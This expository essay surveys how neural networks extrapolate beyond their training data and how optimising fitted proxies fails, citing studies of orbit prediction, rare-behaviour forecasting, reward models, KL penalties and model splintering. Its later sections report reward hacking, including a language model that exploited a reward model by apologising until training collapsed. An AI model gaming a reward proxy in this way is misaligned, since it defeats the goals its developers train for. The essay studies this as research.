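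Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different kind of levelling off in networks that process images and text. They tested the networks on inputs such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards the best constant prediction, which is the single output that would minimise average training error if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier of ten equally common objects, this prediction gives each object a probability of 10%. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, but not for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network.

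The proposed explanation is that training aligns each layer's weights with the features of familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs match those weights less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants in the network determine most of the output. Designers can use this effect. Suppose a network earns 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If there are ten equally common labels, always guessing the same one would lose 3.5 points on average. The best constant choice is therefore to abstain, and the network tends to do so more when its input is unfamiliar.

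The straight lines and the constants are compatible because Xu and colleagues mostly moved inputs further out along directions from the origin, while Kang and colleagues changed the pattern of the input. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a related account of the second case, finding that extrapolation fails when an input needs features that the training data never used. In the paper's network, the digits seen in training separated clearly, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together.

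In all these cases, the network's behaviour outside its data comes from its design and training method, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean. Broader training can extend the range of conditions the data cover, but it doesn't determine how the network behaves outside that range.

### When almost every input is outside the hull

The edge of the data is harder to locate when inputs have thousands of dimensions. King and Zeng's test counts a prediction as extrapolation if the new point lies outside the convex hull of the data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the hull, even one from the same distribution as the training data.

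A looser test shows why. Take 1,000 data points with 1,000 independent variables. A new point has a 999/1001 chance of falling between the lowest and highest observed values of any one variable. Its chance of doing so for all of them is

$$\left(\frac{999}{1001}\right)^{1000}\approx13.5\%$$

The hull fills only a small part of the box that these ranges define, so the chance of landing inside the hull is much lower still.

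Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the data unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ data points. For *d* = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion. Each photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection, has 150,528 numbers, and the training set contains about a million photographs.

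New images can fall outside the hull of the training images even when they are described by a network's internal features instead of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 features that a trained network computes for each ImageNet photograph and selected some at random. The hull of the training images contained 90% of the test images with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Networks often classify new photographs correctly anyway, so being outside the hull can't be what makes them fail.

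Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the features have a simpler structure. He compressed the activity of the last hidden layer into a few dimensions and found that most test samples then lay inside the hull, but he agreed that the hull doesn't seem to be the relevant criterion. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that image classification still requires extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space, and described its extent as "significant yet limited".

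This gives some support to Sambanis and Michaelides, who complained that the hull test flags more cases as the number of variables grows. King and Zeng's inequality is less affected, because it depends on distance, and a point outside the hull can be very close to the data. But distance is useful only if it reflects differences that change the outcome. A new photograph of a cat may differ from earlier ones in thousands of pixels that hardly affect the answer, while a sketch of a cat may differ in ways that matter more. With high-dimensional inputs, judging which differences matter usually takes some knowledge of the subject.

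### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network might acquire that knowledge by learning to predict. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999.

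They then trained it further on a related task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$ for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance *r*. For each of five samples of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described its predictions, and got five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and one made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 $m_1$)), which ignores distance. When they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

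The orbit of a small planet doesn't reveal the planet's mass, so the network couldn't have calculated the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the extra training data. That left only the effect of distance to account for within each system.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal ones. When the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, the networks often misplaced pieces, but frequently in ways that left the same moves legal. The networks had apparently learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

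Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to past positions during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. When the network could use 100 past positions, its internal values encoded the size and orientation of the ellipse (*R*² about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9), but when it could use only two, they encoded the force (about 0.999) better than the ellipse.

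Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law. If **a** is the acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* is a short time step,

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)\approx2\,\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)+\mathbf a\bigl(\mathbf r(t)\bigr)\,\Delta t^2$$

They are not enough to trace an ellipse, so the network has to use something like the force.

The networks with longer histories, which fitted ellipses, also forecast orbits more accurately because they were less sensitive to noise. Choosing a network by its accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore favor one that hadn't learned the force law. That network would presumably fail near a second star, where paths are no longer ellipses. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and they call the link between learning the force and extrapolating well speculative. But the networks learned the force precisely only when the researchers imposed an assumption about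 the mechanism, that the next position depends on just the last two.

There is still some dispute about whether these tests measure what a network has learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a network to a new task can corrupt the physics it had already learned. If so, failures after extra training may understate how much physics the original network had learned.

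### Language models and altered laws

Newton's law of gravitation is in language models' training data, so they don't need to discover it from orbits. Vafa and colleagues also gave three models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at 10 of them, without saying that the 10 values were forces. In the paper's example prompt, each value times the squared distance from the sun is about 0.0212, so an inverse-square law fits well. Most of the models' predictions were still poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models date from mid-2025 and are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

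Researchers have since built tests in which the textbook law is wrong. For example, if a force falls with the cube of distance instead of the square, a model that relies on memory predicts a quarter of the force at twice the distance, while one that follows the evidence predicts an eighth. *SciGame* (2026) pairs real laws with altered versions to distinguish memory from use of evidence. It compares models that have only their prior knowledge with models that also get a fixed set of data or can gather their own.

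NewtonBench is a similar test that covers altered laws in 12 areas of physics. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran it on Gemini models and checked both the formula a model submits and its predictions for 5,000 inputs. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) lets agents place test particles in simulated worlds with unusual forces. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) changes one law at a time in a simulated room and keeps one room normal for comparison. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registered its plans before testing the models.

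A model that does well on such tests can learn a new regime by observing it. This is valuable, but it isn't extrapolation in the sense of predicting a regime before seeing it, because each experiment adds the new conditions to the data. A stricter version would prevent the model from experimenting beyond some distance, then evaluate its predictions at larger distances. The current tests are also easier than real science in some ways; for example, SciGame's simulators have no measurement noise. With three repetitions per condition, small differences between models could be due to chance.

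### Learning how tasks are related

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) gives a network an explicit assumption about how tasks are related. In one example, a cannon has fired shots at speeds from 30 to 60 and must now hit a target that requires a speed of 65. An ordinary network tends to repeat roughly what happened at 60. The paper's method starts from the shot at 60 and applies the change that an increase of 5 produced elsewhere in the data.

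Without air resistance, the range is proportional to the square of the speed, so raising the speed from 60 to 65 should increase the range from 3,600 units to 4,225. A prediction of 3,600 would be 15% too low. Raising the speed from 50 to 55 added 525 units, and adding the same amount to 3,600 gives 4,125, which is only 2% too low. The method can do better than this because it learns how the effect of a change depends on the starting point.

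For quadratic functions with parameters outside the training range, an ordinary network had a mean squared error of about 120,000, and giving it the true parameters barely helped. The relational method reduced the error to 733. The gains were smaller for other function families. For exponentials, for example, the error fell from 1.25 to 0.80.

The relational method was also compared with standard fine-tuning on Qwen and Mistral language models. In one task, the model had to decide whether a hidden subset of bits contained an odd number of ones. It was trained on subsets of two to five bits and tested on subsets of six. Standard fine-tuning reached 52.9% accuracy, close to guessing, and the relational method reached 66.1%. On new combinations of familiar text operations, accuracy rose from 19.8% with standard fine-tuning to 45.3% with the relational method. Asking the model to reason step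 by step and taking a majority vote over 16 answers gave 30.2%.

These aren't frontier models, and a current agent that can run code could find the hidden bits by solving a system of equations, so the results are better evidence of what a network learns from examples alone than of what current agents can do. For tasks like these two, Ousherovitch and Wang also had to specify how the tasks were related when training the relational method, and the required change must already appear somewhere in the training data. When they supplied the right relation at test time as well, accuracy rose to 100% on the bits and 76.0% on the text operations. This suggests that much of the error without the supplied relation came from choosing the wrong one.

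### Diffusion models outside their training region

Image generators seem to be the best case for extrapolation without a stated assumption. A diffusion model learns from training images with noise added, and it generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. If each of an image's *d* numbers receives noise with standard deviation σ, the noisy copy lies almost exactly σ√*d* from the original (which is shrunk slightly as the noise is added). For *d* = 4,096, the distance is 64σ, give or take about 1%. The noisy copies used in training therefore lie in thin shells around the training images.

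Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, found that a large model generating a new image left these shells after a few steps. Training therefore hadn't directly determined most of the steps.

The model can create new images only by leaving the shells. A model that learned its training objective perfectly everywhere would only reproduce its training images, and the trained model did almost the same inside the shells. When Song and colleagues added noise to a training image, the model usually returned the original unless the noise was very strong. They also found that enlarging the region covered by training made models generalise worse, because the additional training also pulls them back towards the training images.

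This is a real success outside the training region, but the standard is as lenient as it was for the generated rainstorms, because many different images count as a good picture of a dog. Predicting a planet's next position is a stricter test, since only one answer is correct.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers also need to predict how a model will behave once many more people use it. A test of 1,000 requests can easily miss behaviour that will appear among billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to this problem.

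A language model can give different answers to the same request, so each request has some probability *p* of producing a particular harmful answer. Even if no test request produces it, some have a higher *p* than others. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, the case γ = 0 in extreme value theory. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the chance of exceeding ψ, using the ten highest scores in the test. If the line has slope −*c*, the highest probability to expect among *n* requests, $p_n$, follows a power law on a logarithmic scale:

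$$-\log p_n=A\,n^{-1/c}$$

where *A* is a constant.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 100,000 has a 1.7% chance and the worst in a million has a 6.5% chance. But the slope estimated from ten scores is imprecise. Even an efficient estimate would have a standard error of about a third of the slope, and an error of that size would change the forecast for a million requests to about 2% or 16%.

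Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their base models. They used at most 1,000 requests to make forecasts for much larger sets, and compared the results with a log-normal model fitted to all the test requests. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal model |
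|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal model underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, and the extreme value method did so 34% of the time. This would be expected if ordinary requests, which determine most of the log-normal fit, contain little information about the worst ones. The extreme value forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so a minority must have missed by far more.

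The errors were smaller in a second test, on whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose certain answers to multiple-choice questions, such as power-seeking ones. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. When no test request had raised the probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most useful, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

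The later sets of requests were at most 5,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to billions would go much further than anything Jones and colleagues checked. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same distribution. Real users may change their requests when the first ones fail, and they find new uses for a model. The limit theorems don't cover these changes, so developers would have to keep collecting new requests and refitting the tail.

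### From smaller models to larger ones

Developers also extrapolate from small training runs to large ones. Liu and colleagues' work on orbits includes an example of how this can go wrong. They measured how well small networks learned which position each bin represented, using simple waves as data. With *D* training tokens (units of data) and *V* bins, the unexplained share of the variation closely followed

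$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

They fitted this formula to runs with about 6,000 to 100,000 tokens and 64 to 1,024 bins. For 7,000 bins and 100 million tokens, it gives about 0.00004. But when they trained networks at up to that scale, the improvement slowed markedly as the data grew. Vafa and colleagues' network had 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, for which the formula gives about 0.0000001, but the measured value was 0.14. Orbits are more complicated than simple waves, which may explain part of that gap, but the trend had already weakened on the waves.

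A trend can also depend on where one measures it. In Song and colleagues' diffusion models, larger networks came closer to the exact solution of the training problem inside the training region but moved further from it outside, in the region that produces new images. The training error alone would have shown only the convergence.

Predicting an ability is harder still, because a steady improvement in one measure can produce a sudden change in another. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all be right, and each larger model has half the error rate per step of the one before. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the task changes as follows.

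| Errors per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 120 billion |
| 20% | 1 in 70,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 190 |
| 5% | 7.7% |
| 2.5% | 28% |

A hundred attempts by either of the first two models would almost certainly all fail, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly a few models later. Measuring errors at each step would reveal the trend much earlier, as would estimating small chances of success, much as Jones and colleagues estimate small chances of harm. Forecasts from either method would still depend on the error rate continuing to halve in models that nobody has trained yet.

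## Optimising a fitted measure beyond the range where it was checked

Using a fitted measure to choose between options can itself create new conditions, because the options with the highest scores are rare and may be unlike anything in the data. Suppose a company finds that a test predicts job performance fairly well among its 50 employees, then hires the top scorer from 10,000 applicants. That applicant has probably scored higher than any of the 50, so the company is extrapolating, and it would extrapolate further with more applicants.

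The test is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Regressional and extremal failures

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its relation to the goal. Selecting on the proxy is enough to produce two of them.

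In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing a high score selects for high error as well as for the goal. For example, the applicant with the highest score is probably good at the job, but probably also had a lucky day. This happens with every inexact measure. If the error is normally distributed, the top scorer is still the best choice, but will be less impressive than the score suggests.

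In the extremal form, selection reaches conditions where the old relation no longer holds. Sometimes this happens because the fitted model was too simple. Suppose a drug's benefit at dose *x* is $x-0.1x^2$, and researchers have tested only doses from 0 to 1. A straight line with slope 0.9 fits the benefit in that range to within 0.0125, but it predicts that the benefit keeps rising with dose. The true benefit peaks at a dose of 5, and above 10 the drug does harm. Other times the process itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind, which varies with height differently above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

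(The other two forms are causal and adversarial. A teacher who raises the grades directly doesn't improve learning, and people with different goals may exploit a proxy for their own ends.)

### How much of a high score is real

Let *V* be an option's true value, *X* the error and *U* = *V* + *X* the score. Assume that *V* and *X* are independent with mean 0. If both are normal, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, the expected true value of an option with score *u* is

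$$E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u$$

With equal variances, half of any score is real, however extreme it is.

If the error instead follows Student's *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance of 1, the correlation between score and true value is still 0.71. Checking that correlation on ordinary options therefore wouldn't distinguish the two error distributions.

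| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, *t* error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the *t* error, the expected value peaks at a score of about 3, then falls towards the average of 0 as the score rises. About one option in 64 scores above 3. The best of 1,000 options usually scores above 6, so someone who searches 1,000 options would have done better to search fewer.

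To see why, compare how likely a score of *u* is for an option worth *v* and for one worth 0. If *f* is the density of the error, the ratio is $f(u-v)/f(u)$. For a normal error with variance 1, this equals $e^{uv-v^2/2}$, so when *v* is positive, higher scores are ever stronger evidence of value. For a power-law error with tail index α, it is about

$$\left(\frac{u}{u-v}\right)^{\alpha+1}$$

which approaches 1 as *u* grows. A very high score is then almost no evidence of value, because a huge error explains it equally well whether the option is good or mediocre. An exponential tail lies between the two. The ratio settles at a constant above 1, and the expected value levels off.

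Heavy tails can also help. If the true value *V* has a heavier tail than the error *X*, the most extreme scores are due almost entirely to *V*.

### How selective one can be

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the proxy further does not help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. For a goal distributed evenly between 0 and 1, they find the weak form when the proxy's errors follow an exponential distribution and the strong form when they follow a power law.

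They also estimate when the trouble starts. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options, the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$$

With power-law errors, their rough advice is not to select a smaller fraction of the options than ε. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 is then good only for selecting about the top half, and one with 0.99 for the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, the limit is roughly $e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}$, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative up to the top one in 50 billion.

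The strict rule depends on the goal having an upper limit. In another example, where both quantities have power-law tails, with an index of 6 for the goal and 2.5 for the error, and ε is 1/256, selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in 4 million. So a correlation doesn't show how hard one can safely select unless one also knows something about both tails.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

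Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy fitted to ordinary answers, and during training the language model may start to write answers unlike any that people compared.

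To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the language model as it was before this training. The standard penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where *Q*(*x*) is the base model's probability of giving answer *x* and *P*(*x*) is the trained model's.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. Giving an answer with a reward above some high level *t* about once in every *t* answers is enough to raise the average by about 1 or more. The table shows the divergence this requires when the base model's reward exceeds *t* with probability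 $t^{-3}$ and with probability $e^{-t}$.

| Reward level *t* | Divergence, power-law tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With a power-law tail, the base model already gives extreme answers often enough that training can make them more common while diverging very little from it. Almost all the other answers stay the same. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence hardly changes its average, so the model receives enormous rewards but is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means only that all the benefit of training disappears.

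The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence to a set limit. However, they also proved that weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

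To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts that a language model had written. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-reward sequences. A model that gave the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, and doing so would take more than 13 units of divergence.

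This is decent evidence against an extremely heavy tail, but 16,000 samples are too few to show what happens once in a billion answers. The measurements are also of the reward, while the theorems depend on the error. A light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error, but nobody can observe the error directly without knowing the true value.

### When the error depends on the goal

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported in 2023 that true quality first rose and then fell as they optimised language models against reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern consistent across training methods and model sizes. If error had light tails and were independent of true value, harder optimisation would never do harm. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the decline is that error and true value aren't independent.

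Critics of the additive model mainly object to its independence assumption. The error can always be defined as *U* − *V*, so adding it to *V* assumes nothing, but treating it as independent is a strong assumption. People worry about proxies because they behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, where the error is least likely to resemble random noise. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score answers highly if they contained apologies. The language model learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. A model can add an apology to every answer, so this error doesn't average out as random noise would.

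Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice. They reply that they set out to study the regressional form, which they consider less important overall than the extremal form, and wanted to show that optimisation can fail even under this favourable assumption. This defends their warning well, because their theorem about the penalty doesn't require independence. The theorem that offers comfort does require it, so the objection makes it much less reassuring to find that reward models are light-tailed.

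Weaker assumptions don't restore that comfort. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, *V* is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when *V* is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But a score of 10 requires either a true value of 10 or an ordinary option with an error of about 9, and the second is vastly more likely. The expected true value therefore never gets far above 1, however high the score. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among ordinary options, the highest scores favour those near 1.)

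*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for goals whose values lie within a fixed range. If the error is normal and its variance depends on the true value, the most extreme scores come from options at the true value with the largest error variance. For example, if a reward model is least reliable on the worst answers, selecting hard enough for a high score will pick those answers.

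Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence in two worked cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with covariance *c*, and the share of an extreme score that is real becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+c}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2+2c}$$

If the goal and the error have equal variances, the share is still one half, whatever their covariance. The share can turn negative if the error varies more than the goal and tends to be high where the goal is low. But the proxy would then be negatively correlated with the goal in ordinary cases too, which a simple check would reveal.

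Their second case is more troubling. The goal is exponential with mean 1, and large errors are more common where the goal is low:

$$P(X>x\mid V=v)=e^{-v(x^\alpha-1)},\qquad x\ge1$$

Across all options, the error has a power-law tail with index α, but among options whose error exceeds a large *x*, the average goal value is only $x^{-\alpha}$. A score above 100 almost always comes from a large error, so the expected goal value at such scores is about 1/10,000 if α is 2 and 1/1,000,000 if α is 3. Selecting only options that score above 100 therefore does much worse than choosing at random, and the result is worse when the tail is lighter (larger α).

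This distribution is contrived, but a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how a similar dependence could arise. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already consumed, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539.

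### Tests on reward models

Gui and colleagues tested reward models in best-of-*N* selection, where a language model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks one. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of answers at quantile *u* of the scores, so that *u* = 0.99 means a score higher than 99% of the others. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

With *N* = 64, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still lead to bad choices, because errors confined to that 1% hardly affect the average. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that over-optimisation in reinforcement learning comes mainly from errors among high-reward answers. *CriticHack* (2026) found that overall accuracy did not reveal errors of this kind in a reward model that judges robots from images.

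The main test used public data from 2024, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were better than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. For one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at *N* = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at *N* = 32. Three others lowered accuracy even at *N* = 2, and by 7.6 to 17.1 points at *N* = 32.

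Gui and colleagues then tested which measures predict the cases where limiting *N* would help. A measure of true quality in the top eighth of scores ranked such a case above an ordinary one 98% of the time, and ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97% of the time. The spread of the scores' tail did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is further reason not to treat a light-tailed reward as evidence that optimisation is safe. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports gains from adjusting the selection rule to the tail of the scores, but it uses rewards between 0 and 1, and "heavy-tailed" there means that many answers score close to the maximum.

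A test at moderate *N* can also miss a failure at larger *N*. In simulations with *t*-distributed errors, quality peaked and then fell before *N* reached 512 when the errors had between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although the theory implies it must eventually fall. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extending a rising curve beyond the largest *N* tested.

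Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. They therefore made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising each reward's absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They trained a small language model on these rewards and scored it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed.

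The transformation doesn't change the order of the answers, so it would not have affected best-of-*N* selection. It matters in reinforcement learning because training maximises the average reward, which a few very large rewards can dominate.

Zhang and colleagues got steadier results from the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more severely:

$$D_a(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{a-1}\log\sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{a-1},\qquad a>1$$

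In the earlier power-law example, getting a reward above 1,000 on one answer in 1,000 produces a KL divergence of 0.013. The Rényi divergence for the same change, with *a* = 2, is 6.9. In the experiments, the stronger model's scores usually rose and levelled off instead of collapsing. But the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove only limits how far the proxy reward can rise, and doesn't ensure that the true value rises with it.

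### When the goal's own concepts stop applying

All these calculations assume that every option has a definite true value *V*. In a new regime, the concepts that define the goal may stop applying, and it may be unclear what *V* means. Stuart Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, a series of posts, calls this model splintering. He describes a model as

$$M=\{F,E,Q\}$$

where *F* is a set of features, such as temperature or colour, *E* is the set of environments in which the model is roughly valid, and *Q* is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. Listing the environments makes the model's range of validity part of its definition.

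His standard example is a gas. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and it works under ordinary conditions. The van der Waals equation refines it:

$$\left(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V-nb)=nRT$$

Here *V* is the volume, and *a* and *b* are constants, different for each gas, that account for the attraction between molecules and the space they take up. For one mole of nitrogen or carbon dioxide at 300 K in 25 litres, the two equations agree to within half a percent. In 1 litre, the ideal law predicts 24.9 bar for both gases, while the van der Waals equation predicts 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. One mole in one litre at 300 K is therefore a single environment under the ideal law, but a different one for each gas under the van der Waals equation.

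Armstrong's slides, *“Generalised” models*, continue the sequence to models of bouncing atoms and then to quantum models. In the atomic model, pressure is an average over many collisions, so an instruction to keep the pressure steady is clear for a full tank but not for a box containing three atoms.

The same thing can happen to a goal. Let *q* map each environment in the new model to the old environment that it refines. A goal *R* from the old model can carry over as any *R*\* for which

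$$R^*(e)=R(q(e))$$

in every environment the old model covered. Suppose a robot earns a point for each red cube it puts in a bin, and during training every red object is a cube and every cube is red. Counting red objects and counting cubes give identical rewards, as does any weighted average of the two. When a blue cube arrives, they disagree. In Armstrong's terms, a goal has splintered when several natural ways of carrying it over disagree in the new environments.

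People's goals can also become ambiguous when circumstances change. Armstrong's slides mention a Croatian communist who was also a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Those loyalties were compatible until Yugoslavia broke up, after which this person's strong preferences had no clear implications.

### Concept extrapolation and its critics

Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation as a remedy. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as safely extending a concept or goal from one context to a more general one. An AI system would track several ways to extend its goal and detect when they begin to conflict. It would then ask people which one they meant, or act cautiously until this was clear.

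Suppose a system has learned from videos to make people happy. It might value happy people ($R_1$) or videos of happy people ($R_2$), since both fit its training. One cautious rule is to maximise $\log R_1+\log R_2$. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are each proportional to the resources spent on them, the rule divides the resources equally. The half spent on videos is wasted, but the other half makes people happy, whereas a system that had settled on the wrong goal would spend nothing on making people happy. The rule only helps if the right goal is among the candidates.

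Critics have asked how splintering differs from underspecification, the machine-learning term for when many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently in use. The two seem to differ little for the robot, or for the O-ring curves that agreed on every warm launch. Armstrong's definition also depends on which extensions of a goal count as "natural". This is Goodman's problem again, because "count red objects, except the next one" also fits the training data.

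Armstrong answers that the usual methods start with a complete list of hypotheses and choose among them, while the hard part is accounting for a feature that nobody thought to include. Draper faced the same difficulty when he tried to reserve some probability for "other", and the notation of generalised models doesn't solve it.

His distinction between two kinds of human uncertainty is more useful. The robot's designer knows whether colour or shape matters, so can answer a question about the blue cube. The Yugoslav nationalist may have had no answer in 1992, and no amount of data about what they wanted in the 1980s could supply one.
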